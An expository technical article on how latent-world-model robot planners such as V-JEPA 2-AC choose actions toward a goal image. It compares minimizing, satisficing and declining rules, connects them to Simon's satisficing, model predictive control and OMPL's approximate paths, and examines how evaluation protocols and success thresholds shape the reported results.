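# Minimizing versus satisficing latent distance in goal-conditioned control

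## How a planner steers toward a goal image

In goal-conditioned control, a part of robotics and machine learning, an agent receives its target as an input at run time, so one trained system can perform many tasks. The target can be a set of coordinates, a sentence or a photograph. If it is a photograph, it shows the scene as it should look at the end, for example with the gripper closed around a cup, and the robot has to find movements that turn the present scene into the pictured one.

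Comparing the two images pixel by pixel works badly, because a passing shadow changes many pixels while a slightly misplaced cup changes few. Many systems therefore pass both images through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a long list of numbers, and measure the distance between the two lists, called the latent distance. Usually the agent minimizes this distance, taking the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal, even if that outcome is still far from it. Other rules satisfice, accepting any outcome within a set tolerance. Still others make the robot halt or ask for help when no predicted outcome is close enough. V-JEPA 2-AC, a planner that Meta's research lab FAIR published in 2025 and ran on physical robot arms, is a useful example for understanding the choice between these rules because it has few enough parts to describe in full.

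### The encoder and the world model

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained the encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip and trained the network to predict the encoded form of the hidden patches from the visible ones, which requires no human labels. They then froze the encoder's weights. The encoder turns a frame of 256 by 256 pixels into a feature map, a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or 360,448 in total. The goal embedding is the feature map that the same encoder produces from the goal image.

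The second part is a predictor with about 300 million parameters. It takes the feature maps so far, the position and orientation of the robot's hand, and an action, and predicts the feature map a quarter of a second later. An action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for the gripper. A learned model that predicts the next encoded state from the current one and an action is called a world model. The "AC" in the name stands for "action-conditioned".

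The team trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm by remote control. They used no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded. Training reduced the distance between the predicted and actual next feature map, and a second loss term fed the predictor's output back in for one more step. Terver, Yang and colleagues later found a bug in that second term, which compared the prediction with a frame one step too early (*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, 2025). On their test videos of a Franka arm, the published model planned much worse than versions they retrained with the bug fixed. The robot results below therefore probably understate what the method can do.

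### The energy

To plan, V-JEPA 2-AC assigns every candidate sequence of actions a single number, the energy:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat a_{1:T};\, z_k, s_k, z_g) = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ is the feature map of the current camera frame, $s_k$ the current state of the hand, $z_g$ the goal embedding, and $\hat a_{1:T}$ a candidate sequence of $T$ actions. $P$ is the predictor, run forward $T$ times, so $P(\hat a_{1:T}; s_k, z_k)$ is the feature map it predicts for the end of the sequence. The double bars with the subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of the two feature maps. The plan is the sequence with the lowest energy.

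All 360,448 entries carry the same weight in that sum, so a cell that shows the back wall counts as much as one that shows the gripper, regardless of which differences matter for the task. The hand's current position is an input, but the goal position in centimetres is not, so the only information about where the hand should end up is in the goal image.

Related planners use the same scheme with different details. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) squares the differences instead of taking their absolute values. Terver and colleagues write the energy in a general form that allows any measure of dissimilarity and an optional second term, which compares the robot's readings of its own joints and position with those at the goal. In their tests, the L2 distance, which is built on squared differences, consistently gave better plans than L1.

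### One planning cycle

V-JEPA 2-AC cannot try every possible action, so it searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples actions at random and narrows the sampling toward the ones that score well. For the manipulation experiments, Assran and colleagues planned only one action ahead ($T = 1$), and one cycle went as follows.

1. The camera takes a frame. The encoder turns it into $z_k$, and the robot reports the state of its hand, $s_k$.
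2. CEM draws 800 candidate actions from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean zero and variance one. A cap limits each action to about 13 cm of hand movement, because the training data contained few larger ones.
3. The predictor computes a feature map for each candidate, and the energy formula gives its distance to the goal embedding.
4. CEM keeps the 10 candidates with the lowest energy, sets the mean and variance of the bell curve to match them, and draws the next 800 from the new curve. It does this for 10 rounds, which makes 8,000 scored candidates.
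5. The mean of the last curve becomes the chosen action.
6. The arm carries out the action and comes to rest. The camera takes a new frame and the cycle starts over.

With V-JEPA 2, the robot executes an average of good candidate actions, which need not match any action that the search scored. Meta's plain-language *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) simplifies this slightly and describes the robot as executing the top-rated action.

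One cycle took 16 seconds on a single graphics card, which is slow for a robot, but planning by generating video is much slower. The same search with Cosmos, a video-generation model, took four minutes per action, even with a tenth of the candidates.

These settings vary between planners. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) draws 300 candidates, keeps 30 and runs 30 rounds. It plans five steps ahead and executes the whole plan, which covers 25 steps of the simulated environment, before it takes in a new observation. V-JEPA 2-AC can also plan further ahead, in which case it executes only the first action before replanning. Engineers call this receding-horizon or model-predictive control.

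The case for replanning often comes from the way prediction errors grow. Terver and colleagues derive a bound for a simplified predictor that looks only at the latest state. Let $\delta$ be the largest error the predictor makes in a single step from a true feature map, and let $\Lambda$ be the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. After $H$ steps without a new camera frame, the error is at most

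$$\delta\,\frac{\Lambda^{H}-1}{\Lambda-1} \qquad (\Lambda \neq 1).$$

With an illustrative magnification of 1.5, the error limit for eight steps is 49 times as large as for one. By the triangle inequality, the energy (the predicted distance to the goal) can differ from the distance the same actions would really produce by as much as the prediction error. A new frame after every action resets the starting error to zero.

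### How close the arm came

The cleanest test is single-goal reaching, where the arm has to move its hand to the place shown in one goal image. Assran and colleagues ran three such tasks and measured the physical distance between the hand and its goal position after each action. In all three, the distance shrank with every step and the hand ended less than 4 cm from the goal. The robots were in two labs that do not appear in the training data, and the team collected no new data there, but they did try several camera positions by hand before settling on one that worked. Camera position matters because the predictor has to infer the arm's directions, such as left, from the image, and its inferred directions are off by an angle that depends on where the camera is.

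The individual actions were mediocre. For one reaching task, the team mapped the energy over a range of sideways and forward movements. The correct action was a 10 cm move along one axis, but the energy was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in that direction. Replanning makes up for much of this error, because an arm that covered half the remaining distance each time would get from 10 cm to under 1 cm in four actions. It is less clear why the real arm stopped improving earlier. Terver and colleagues observe that small physical movements near a goal hardly change the latent distance, which may be part of the reason.

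Reaching suits this planner because every movement that makes the scene look more like the goal image also moves the arm in the right direction. The arm did worse on tasks involving objects. Over ten trials in each lab, it grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. Newer systems perform much better. On the simulated arm tasks in *Slot-JEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1, the successor model, succeeds 35.2% of the time and Slot-JEPA 86.1%.

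### Three decisions the formula does not make

The energy formula returns an action for every pair of images, because 10 of any 800 candidates will have the lowest energies, however large those energies are. CEM uses only the order of the candidates. If every energy were doubled or increased by a million, CEM would select the same 10 in each round and the arm would make the same move. The size of the smallest distance therefore has no influence on what the robot does, even though it is the one quantity that might indicate whether the goal is close or hopeless.

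If the goal image shows a different kitchen, no movement of the arm can produce that scene. The planner will still find a movement that brings the predicted feature map slightly closer to the goal's, and the arm will make that movement before the system takes a new frame and plans again. Terver and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may not be feasible when they describe their plans as coming "without theoretical guarantees on the feasibility of the plan". The cycle also continues when the hand is already where it should be. The best action may then be close to no movement at all, but an error in the predictor can cause the hand to move away again.

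They also show both problems in simulation. In Metaworld, a set of simulated arm tasks, models that used only vision brought the arm near the goal, where it oscillated. In one 100-step episode that they plot, an arm controlled with a search method other than CEM stayed stuck against a wall. The energy of its best plans remained visibly higher than in a CEM run that got near the goal but failed through imprecision. These energy values distinguished the blocked arm from the imprecise one and were available at every step, but neither planner used them to stop.

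Something outside the formula therefore has to end the attempt. *Slot-JEPA* sets a limit of 100 planning steps. The planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) repeats its cycle until the robot reaches the goal or uses up its budget of interactions, and the energy it minimizes defines neither condition. For pick-and-place tasks, V-JEPA 2-AC moves through a series of goal images on a timer. The evaluator judges success separately, usually by testing physical positions.

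A fixed limit lumps together three decisions that an agent could make separately.

**When to stop searching for a plan.** The search takes place within a planning cycle, while the arm stands still. V-JEPA 2-AC always runs 10 rounds, even if it finds a good enough action in the third. Stopping earlier would save computing time but, if done too soon, would result in a worse action.

The planner decides whether to stop acting between cycles, after the arm has moved and the camera has taken a new frame. It uses the observed residual distance, which is the latent distance between the current scene and the goal. This distance doesn't depend on a prediction, but the encoder can still give two different scenes similar latents.

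Before its first movement, the agent has observed only the starting scene, so it must decide whether to attempt the goal from the predicted residual distance, which is the energy of the best plan it has found. A high value can mean that the goal is out of reach, that the search was too short, that the predictor is wrong, or that the goal is reachable but takes more steps than the plan covers. With a horizon of one action and a cap of 13 cm, almost any goal across the table takes more steps than the plan covers.

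An agent can get one of these decisions right and the others wrong. For example, a planner that ends its search at the first acceptable action saves time in every cycle but may never stop moving.

A goal-conditioned policy is a network that takes the current image and the goal image and outputs an action directly, without a planner's search at run time. Assran and colleagues compared their planner with one such policy, Octo, which they trained further on Droid to imitate the recorded movements. For each training example, they picked a frame up to 20 steps later in the same recording and treated it as the goal, so that the recorded actions became a demonstration of how to reach it. Octo matched the planner on reaching, with 100% success in both labs, but grasped the cup in only 15% of attempts. Zhou and colleagues argue that a policy has to contain the solution to every task by the time training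 ends, whereas a planner can work out a new one at run time. A policy is faster, however, because it skips the thousands of predictions behind each planned action. *LeWAM* (2026) combines the two approaches by training a single model that can either act directly or score sampled actions with its own predictions. A policy has no search to stop early, but it too produces an action for whatever goal image it receives, so someone still has to decide when it should stop and which goals it should refuse.

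## Four rules for choosing among plans

In each planning cycle, the search produces a set of candidate plans and a predicted distance for each. V-JEPA 2-AC always bases its action on the lowest distances. A planner could use the same distances differently, and the choice of rule matters when a good plan appears early in the search or when every plan is bad.

Let $p_1, p_2, \dots$ be the plans in the order the planner finds them, and let $d_i$ be the predicted latent distance between the end of plan $p_i$ and the goal embedding. The search budget is $N$ plans, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the agent accepts. The closest plan within the budget is $p_m$, where $m = \arg\min_{i \le N} d_i$. The first acceptable plan is $p_f$, where $f = \min\{i : d_i \le \varepsilon\}$. Unlike the closest plan, an acceptable plan may not exist.

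1. Minimizing: score all $N$ plans and execute $p_m$, however large $d_m$ is.
2. Open-ended satisficing: execute $p_f$ as soon as it turns up, and keep searching until then, without a budget.
3. Satisficing with a fallback: execute $p_f$ if $f \le N$. Otherwise execute $p_m$.
4. Satisficing or declining: execute $p_f$ if $f \le N$. Otherwise execute no plan, and halt or ask for help.

A planner that declines to execute any plan outside the tolerance could also use its full budget and then execute the closest acceptable plan instead of the first one it finds.

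CEM does not fit this scheme perfectly, because it scores plans in batches and V-JEPA 2-AC then executes an average that it has not scored. Running the predictor once more on that average would give its distance and add little computation to the 8,000 predictions already made.

### A worked example

A hypothetical planner has a tolerance of 8 and a budget of three plans. For goal A, it finds plans at distances 30, 6 and 4, in that order. For goal B, which an obstacle blocks, the distances are 60, 41 and 38.

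| Rule | Goal A (30, 6, 4) | Blocked goal B (60, 41, 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizing | Executes the plan at 4 after scoring three | Executes the plan at 38 after scoring three |
| Open-ended satisficing | Executes the plan at 6 after scoring two | Executes nothing and keeps searching |
| Satisficing with a fallback | Executes the plan at 6 after scoring two | Executes the plan at 38 after scoring three |
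| Satisficing or declining | Executes the plan at 6 after scoring two | Halts or asks for help after scoring three |

On goal A, satisficing cuts the search by a third but picks a plan that ends 2 units farther from the goal in latent space. This may be a good trade, but we can't tell from the table, because a small difference in latent distance can correspond to a physical difference that matters for a grasp. The result also depends on which plan the search happens to find first. If it had found the plan at distance 4 before the plan at distance 6, all four rules would have led to the same movement.

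On goal B, the minimizing planner and the planner with a fallback send the arm the same command, so the tolerance has no effect on the movement. The planner with the fallback detects that no plan came within 8 and could report this, but the rule doesn't require it to. If an engineer adds a tolerance to reduce computing time but keeps the fallback, the robot will still move the same way when it cannot reach a goal.

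Under open-ended satisficing, the arm stays still, as it would in a refusal, but the planner never signals that it is stuck. Any real robot needs a time limit on its search, and whoever sets the limit has to choose whether the robot executes the closest plan or declines when time runs out.

Minimizing lets an engineer swap the encoder without adjusting anything, an advantage the example doesn't show. The other rules depend on the size of the distances. If a new encoder tripled them all, the closest plan for goal A would be at 12, and a planner that still used a tolerance of 8 would decline a goal it could reach.

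A short planning horizon causes a similar problem. At the start of a long reach, even V-JEPA 2-AC's best single action ends far from the goal. A planner that refused whenever no action ended within the tolerance would stop immediately, and one using open-ended satisficing would search forever for a single action that crosses the table. A planner with a fallback would take the best available step, plan again, and could come within the tolerance a few cycles later. A planner that replans often therefore normally makes progress through the fallback, and refusing in the first cycle makes sense only if the horizon is long enough to cover the whole task.

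### Simon's satisficing

The idea of taking the first option that is good enough is older than robot planning. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed it in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as an alternative to the economic theory of the time, which assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon saw no evidence that people can do the necessary calculations in situations of any complexity. In his simpler procedure, a person divides the possible outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, examines the options one at a time, and takes the first that leads to a satisfactory outcome. Simon called the boundary between the two groups the "aspiration level", a term from psychology. In a planner, the tolerance sets this boundary, so a larger tolerance means a lower aspiration level.

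In a 1956 follow-up paper, Simon used the verb "satisfice" for this behaviour and contrasted it with "optimize". He also argued that simple rules of choice can be enough for an organism because its environment has properties that make choosing easier.

In one of Simon's 1955 examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or reject each one before seeing the next. He also replied that simply dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation if each additional dollar is worth less to the seller than the one before.

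Only the argument about diminishing value applies to a planner. A planner can store every plan it has scored and return to an earlier one, so looking further only takes time. The case for satisficing in a planner therefore depends on how long the search takes and how little a closer plan would improve the result.

Simon analysed two chess positions in which a sequence of sixteen moves allows roughly $10^{24}$ variations. A player who looks for a clearly winning line, instead of evaluating every variation, needs to examine fewer than 100. This works only if the player can reliably recognize a winning position, and a planner likewise depends on its latent distance to recognize a good outcome.

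In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A person who finds nothing can also widen the search to options they had not considered, and Simon described organisms that rely more on widening the search as more persistent. An open-ended satisficer persists without limit, searching until it finds a satisfactory plan. A planner with a fallback keeps its aspiration level fixed until the budget runs out, then accepts any plan.

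Simon saw a falling aspiration level as useful because a satisfactory option would tend to exist sooner or later. In a robot, the same mechanism could hide a failure. Suppose a planner raises its tolerance by 10 whenever it uses up its budget without success. If its searches for goal B keep producing the same three plans, it will fail at tolerances of 8, 18 and 28, then accept a plan at 38 and treat the blocked goal as reachable.

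An appendix to the 1955 paper shows how far the acceptance price should fall if the seller knows the odds. The best acceptance price on any day equals the amount the seller can expect to receive by refusing that day's offers and setting the best prices from then on. For example, suppose a seller receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000 or $18,000, and has to sell by the third day. The expected price on the third day is $15,000, so that is the acceptance price for the second day. A seller who refuses the first day's offer has an equal chance of getting $18,000 on the second day or waiting until the third day and getting $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price for the first day is $16,500.

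As Simon pointed out, a seller needs almost complete information about future offers to make this calculation. Without it, a seller can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Similarly, setting a planner's tolerance optimally would require knowing how likely further search is to find a closer plan.

In an earlier draft, a memorandum also called *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) gave versions of the rule that require either every possible outcome of an option or the average outcome to reach the cut-off. V-JEPA 2-AC can't use either version because its world model predicts only one outcome for each plan. A tolerance applied to that prediction doesn't account for how wrong the prediction might be.

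Research on restrained agents still uses Simon's vocabulary. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents "aspiration-based" agents as an alternative to quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of actions.

### Terminal costs and terminal constraints

Simon also compared satisficing to finding a feasible plan in linear programming, a mathematical method for tasks such as planning production with limited labour and steel. A feasible plan stays within the limits, and an optimal plan is the best feasible one. Requiring a minimum pay-off adds another limit, and a planner who finds a plan within all the limits can stop without checking whether a better one exists.

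Engineers who use model predictive control, which replans after every step, make the same choice when they specify where a system should end up. One way to include the target is a terminal cost, which penalizes the distance between the target $x^*$ and the last predicted state $x_N$:

$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) + \lVert x_N - x^* \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps in the plan, $u$ is the sequence of inputs, such as a robot's actions, and $\ell$ is the cost of each step, for example the energy it takes. The other way is a terminal constraint, which requires the last state to lie in a set $X_f$ around the target:

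$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_i, u_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_N \in X_f$$

If the target is out of reach, the version with the terminal cost still returns a plan, provided that some plan respects the system's physical limits. That plan ends as close to the target as the other costs make worthwhile. With the terminal constraint, no plan satisfies the problem, and the optimizer returns an infeasibility status. This resembles declining, except that the formula does not specify what the controller should do next. Many designs combine the terminal cost and constraint so that engineers can prove the system will settle at its target.

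A target can also violate the constraint only because the plan is too short to reach it. Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, note that engineers could recalculate the horizon and the terminal set for each new target, but this may take too long while the system is running. They also describe an earlier design that switches to a recovery mode when the problem is infeasible and steers the system back to a region where planning works. This fallback is more useful than halting.

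Their own controller avoids the problem by choosing a substitute target. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \left( \lVert x_i - x_s \rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u_i - u_s \rVert_R^2 \right) + \lVert x_N - x_s \rVert_P^2 + \lVert x_s - x^* \rVert_T^2$$

over both the inputs and the substitute target $x_s$, which has to be a state that the system can hold with a constant input $u_s$. The matrices $Q$, $R$, $P$ and $T$ set the weight of each term. The terminal constraint applies to the substitute, so the real target cannot make the problem infeasible. The last term pulls the substitute towards the real target.

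In their example, the controller can hold any position between −4.95 and 4.95. When the target jumps to −5.5, the system settles at the closest position it can hold. It then follows the target when the target moves to 2. The extra freedom can make the path to the target less efficient, but giving the last term more weight can reduce this inefficiency.

Like a minimizing planner, this controller gets as close as it can to a target it cannot reach. But it comes to rest there, because its designers have an exact linear model and can calculate which states the system can hold. A planner with a learned world model cannot rely on such a calculation, which is one reason its arm may oscillate or push against a wall. Limon and colleagues' formula also includes the gap between the substitute target and the real one as a separate term. An operator could monitor that gap, 0.55 in the example, to detect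 that the target is out of reach.

Rawlings and colleagues, in *Unreachable Setpoints in Model Predictive Control* (2008), studied how a controller should move when its target, or setpoint, is out of reach. The standard method replaces the setpoint with the best steady state the system can hold, and penalizes distance from that state. Their controller instead penalizes distance from the original setpoint. They proved that, with a terminal constraint and an accurate model, the system still settles at the best steady state. Existing methods of proof did not apply to this kind of controller, so they had to develop a new one.

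Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 30 °C in a room that the heating can keep only at 25 °C. Both controllers eventually bring the room to 25 °C, but they do so differently. The standard controller moves the room towards 25 °C whether it starts colder or warmer. The controller that keeps 30 °C in its formula warms a cold room quickly, but if sunshine has heated the room to 28 °C, it lets the temperature fall slowly, because 28 °C is closer to the requested 30 °C. Rawlings and colleagues call this a fast/slow asymmetry.

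The distance to an unreachable target can therefore still be a useful guide, at least when partial progress has value. For example, a room that only reaches 25 °C is still better than a cold one. But a gripper that stops 10 cm short of a cup may have achieved nothing, so the argument for declining is stronger in that case.

### Exact and approximate paths

Motion planners, which search for collision-free paths for robots, usually measure distances in joint angles or positions instead of latents. *RRT.cpp* (Sucan, 2008) implements one such planner, the rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), for the Open Motion Planning Library (OMPL). The planner repeatedly picks a random position, finds the nearest position in its tree, and extends the tree from there towards the random one if the movement causes no collision. After each extension, it measures the distance from the new position to the goal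 and stops if that distance is within the tolerance. Otherwise it records the closest position so far. If time runs out, it returns the path to that position, the remaining distance, and a label marking the path as approximate.

This rule is satisficing with a fallback. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (Gao, Yang and Kingston, 2026) applies it to a tree search in latent space. The label is a valuable addition because the rest of the software can use it to check whether the planner found an acceptable path or ran out of time.

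OMPL's default tolerance is tiny, so a position practically has to coincide with the goal. RRT can meet this tolerance because it sometimes grows towards the goal itself and can then land on it exactly. A world model predicts where an action leads, but it cannot directly supply an action that produces a given feature map. A latent planner with such a small tolerance would therefore almost never find an acceptable plan, and if it fell back on the closest plan it found, it would behave like a minimizing planner.

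When the library has several paths to the same goal, *ProblemDefinition.cpp* (Sucan, 2010) ranks every exact path ahead of every approximate one. It ranks approximate paths by their remaining distance and exact paths by their cost or length, so getting closer to the goal brings no advantage once a path is within the tolerance. In the invented example, this ranking would treat the plans at 6 and 4 as equally near and choose the shorter movement.

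When a search fails, OMPL has separate result codes for an approximate solution, a timeout without a solution, and a problem the planner has judged infeasible. But a programmer can easily miss the difference between an exact and an approximate path, because both count as "true" in a yes-or-no check. If the path is approximate, a program that relies on this check will send the robot along it even though it stops short of the goal. Since June 2018, two more OMPL planners, PRM and RRTConnect, can return approximate paths when they find no exact one.

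MoveIt, a software package for robot arms that uses OMPL for planning, rejects approximate paths. If OMPL returns one, MoveIt reports a planning failure, or a timeout if the search has exceeded its allowed time, and returns no trajectory. The search and the measured distances are the same, so changing the rule from executing the closest plan to refusing takes only a few lines of code. Refusing is a sensible default for an arm, because a path that ends half a metre from a cup is of little use if the next command closes the gripper.

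## What counts as near enough to the goal

The tolerance of 8 in the worked example was arbitrary. To set a real one, an engineer first needs to know which final scenes the evaluator counts as a success. The evaluator is the person or program that scores the attempt, using a success criterion on physical quantities such as positions and angles. A simulator can supply these exactly, but the agent usually sees only images, so its tolerance ε is a limit on latent distance. This limit is useful only if the evaluator would accept most scenes whose embeddings are within ε of the goal embedding.

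If the threshold ε is too loose, the agent stops at scenes that fail the criterion (a false stop). If it is too tight, the agent keeps going after the criterion is met (a missed arrival). A single ε can cause both errors because latent distance and physical distance do not always rank scenes in the same order.

### The evaluator's criteria

Much of the recent evidence comes from a small world model that other researchers can retrain for a few dollars. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together from raw images. The encoder turns each image into 192 numbers, and the planner uses CEM to minimize the squared latent distance to the goal.

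*Supervise What Decides Success* (Hara and Suzuki, 2026) lists the criteria LeWorldModel's evaluation uses for three of its tasks and adds two tasks, stack and coffee, with their own criteria. The radius for TwoRoom, LeWorldModel's fourth task, comes from *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026). All distances in the table are measured from the goal scene.

| Task | What the agent does | Success criterion |
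|---|---|---|
| PushT | A disk pushes a T-shaped block | Combined position error of disk and block under 20 units, block angle within 20° |
| Cube | An arm carries a block | Block within 4 cm |
| Reacher | A two-joint arm takes up a pose | Every joint within 0.05 radians (about 3°) |
| TwoRoom | A dot moves between two rooms through a door | Dot within 16 units |
| Stack | An arm puts one cube on another | Cubes within 4 cm and hand within 2 cm |
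| Coffee | An arm puts a pod into a coffee machine | Pod within 4 cm and hand within 2 cm |

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) divides physical distance by the success threshold to compare tests with different units. An attempt succeeds if the ratio is below 1. In the cube task, where the threshold is 4 cm, a block 3 cm from its goal has a ratio of 0.75. An agent's tolerance can be written the same way, as latent distance divided by ε. The two ratios can fall on opposite sides of 1, so an attempt can fail even though the latent distance is within tolerance, or succeed even though it is not.

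A physical criterion can also describe the task poorly. PushT, in which a disk pushes a block, combines two errors into one number, $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} < 20$, where $a$ is the disk's distance from its goal position and $b$ is the block's. The block can be almost 20 units off if the disk is exactly in place, but has to be within about 6 if the disk is 19 units off. In Hara and Suzuki's trials, the disk accounted for a median of 86% of the squared error, so this test of pushing a block mostly measures where the disk ends up.

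### Choosing a physical threshold

For stack and coffee, Hara and Suzuki took the 4 cm object tolerance from the cube task and first considered the same value for the hand. With that value, 5.4% of stack trials and 22.4% of coffee trials counted as successes before the arm had moved. A hand tolerance of 2 cm reduced these shares to 1.7% and 9.0%, so they fixed it at 2 cm before testing their method. An agent's own tolerance can also be loose enough to accept its starting state, and one latent tree search had to be designed to avoid this.

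They also tested whether the criterion distinguished between goals. For each of 2,000 goals, they drew 200 scenes from other recordings and counted how many would have passed. The pass rate was 0.15% in stack and 4.7% in coffee. Without the condition on the hand, the coffee rate would have been 24.6%, presumably because every coffee recording ends with the pod in the same place in the machine. In coffee, the position of the hand identifies a particular goal scene, even though a person who wants coffee would care only about the pod.

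The cube task has no condition on the hand, so the evaluator counted 745 of the 2,000 trials as successes from the start because the block was already within 4 cm of its goal. An agent that did nothing would have scored 37%. LeWorldModel succeeded in 68.5% of all trials but in only 49.7% of those where the block had to move.

Success rates also depend heavily on the threshold. Hara and Suzuki rescored the stack trials with other hand tolerances, keeping the planner and its movements the same. The success rate was 0.7% at 1 cm, 30.1% at 2 cm, 48.3% at 3 cm and 58.7% at 4 cm.

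### The evaluator does the stopping

In these tests, a trial succeeds and the simulation ends as soon as the criterion is met, provided this happens within 50 steps. The agent does not have to detect that it has reached the goal or stay there. A hand that was about to move past the goal position therefore gets the same score as one that was about to stop there.

The simulator stopped each successful trial as soon as the hand came within 2 cm, and the rescoring used the scene saved at that moment. A hand that has just crossed the 2 cm boundary will rarely be within 1 cm, even if it was about to get there, which probably explains part of the drop to 0.7%. Similarly, 91.5% of PushT trials met the official criterion, but the disk was within 10 units of its goal in only 23.5%. These figures therefore don't measure how precisely the planner would settle if the trials continued.

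The papers that introduced these planners also leave the decision to stop to the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues describe CEM as drawing new samples "until success is achieved" or it reaches a fixed number of rounds. They do not define success there, and they state no latent tolerance. The phrase probably refers to the evaluator's test on the simulated scene, because a predicted feature map contains no positions for a simulator to check. Maes and colleagues limit the search to 30 rounds in PushT and 10 in the other tasks, and the episode to a set number of actions. Neither limit depends on the latent distance to the goal.

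An agent that had to decide when to stop would also have fewer chances to do so. LeWorldModel's planner executes a full 25-step plan before it receives a new image. With a budget of 50 steps, it gets an image of the result only halfway through and at the end, while the evaluator checks after every step. An engineer could easily close this gap by encoding frames while the plan is running.

Without such checks, an agent can leave a goal it has nearly reached. Hara and Suzuki looked at failed coffee trials in which the pod was already in place and only the hand had to move. In 44% of them, the hand came closest to its goal at the end of the first plan and moved away after the planner replanned. These hands had come within 4 cm of the goal but not within 2 cm, so stopping there would have been correct under a 4 cm criterion but a false stop under the 2 cm criterion.

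### One set of weights, two success rates

An evaluation protocol sets the success criterion, how far away the goals are, and how many steps the agent gets. For LeWorldModel, the evaluator picks a starting frame from a recording and uses a later frame of the same recording as the goal image. The recorded agent got from one to the other, so the goal is known to be reachable. A benchmark like this cannot reward an agent for declining a goal, because declining would always be a mistake.

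Singh found two protocols for TwoRoom in the material released with LeWorldModel. The code's evaluation settings placed the goal 25 frames ahead and allowed 50 steps, while the paper's appendix gave 100 frames and 150 steps. Singh ran the published weights under both, with the same 16-unit criterion.

| Goal | Step budget | Successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames ahead | 50 | 42 (84%) |
| 100 frames ahead | 50 | 6 (12%) |
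| 100 frames ahead | 150 | 7 (14%) |
| The recording's own target position | 150 | 4 (8%) |

The shorter protocol reproduces the paper's result of about 87%, and the current version of the paper's appendix gives these values. Tripling the budget for the distant goals added only one success, so a shortage of steps was not the main problem. The first and last rows use the same 50 starting frames, but the average distance to the goal was 46 units in the first and about 136 in the last. An agent that moved at random reached 18% of the goals 25 frames ahead, a higher rate than the trained planner achieved on goals 100 frames ahead.

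The longer protocol also selects an odd set of goals. No recording has more than 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 frames ahead must be the last frame of a recording that ran to the limit. The recorded agent reached its own target in only 91 of these 6,056 recordings, so the goal image usually shows where a failed attempt ran out of time.

With 50 trials per row, these percentages are rough, but a difference between 84% and 14% is far too large to be chance. The difference also matters for setting ε, because nearly all successful runs collected under the short protocol will be short trips, and their final distances may not be typical of longer trips.

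### Whether the encoder can resolve two centimetres

A latent tolerance can replace a 2 cm criterion only if the encoder gives noticeably different outputs for a hand at its goal and a hand 2 cm away. Hara and Suzuki tested a simpler requirement, that a linear formula can recover the hand's position from the encoder's output. They fitted the formula to some frames from the stack task and measured its error on 5,000 others.

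The median error was 3.2 cm for LeWorldModel and 2.1, 3.1 and 4.0 cm for three large, frozen encoders that other teams had trained on general images or video. All four errors exceed the 2 cm limit. LeWorldModel's errors were smaller for the cubes, at 1.8 cm for the one the arm carries and 1.0 cm for the one at the base, both well within the cubes' 4 cm limit.

The result for the hand may overstate the encoder's imprecision, because a linear formula can miss information that the encoder's output contains in another form. The error also depends on the scenes. For the predicted states at the end of LeWorldModel's plans, the median error was 1.5 cm, and 26% had errors above 2 cm. The encoder is therefore near the required precision in this task, but a stopping rule would have to work even in the many scenes where the encoder is not precise enough.

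To improve the precision, Hara and Suzuki added a small linear layer during training. It estimates the quantities in the success criterion, such as the positions of the hand and cube, from the outputs of both the encoder and the predictor. Its errors add to the loss, which pushes the model to represent these quantities accurately. They remove the layer afterward, so the planner still compares latents and needs no position sensors.

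Training on every quantity in the criterion raised the success rate by 5.1 percentage points in stack, 3.5 in PushT and 3.4 in cube. In coffee the rate fell by 0.6 points, which could be chance, although training on the pod's position alone raised it by 3.9. Most of these comparisons rest on a single training run for each version. Five versions trained on both quantities in stack, with different weights and random seeds, gained between 1.4 and 11.4 points, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

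Better precision did not always raise the success rate. When Hara and Suzuki trained on the hand's position only, its error in the stack task fell from 3.2 to 0.14 cm, but the success rate fell by 1.3 points. The arm did better when only the hand had to move and worse when it also had to carry the cube. With a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the same training halved the error in the predicted hand position but lowered the success rate by 5.1 points. Hara and Suzuki could not explain this.

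A linear layer can estimate the hand's position from the few latent directions that carry it, whereas latent distance adds up the differences in every direction. A tolerance on latent distance can therefore miss a 2 cm error that the linear layer would easily detect. Someone who knows the success criterion in advance could keep the layer and apply the tolerance to its estimates in centimetres, but the agent would then need a separate layer for each kind of goal.

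### Why one ε does not fit all goals

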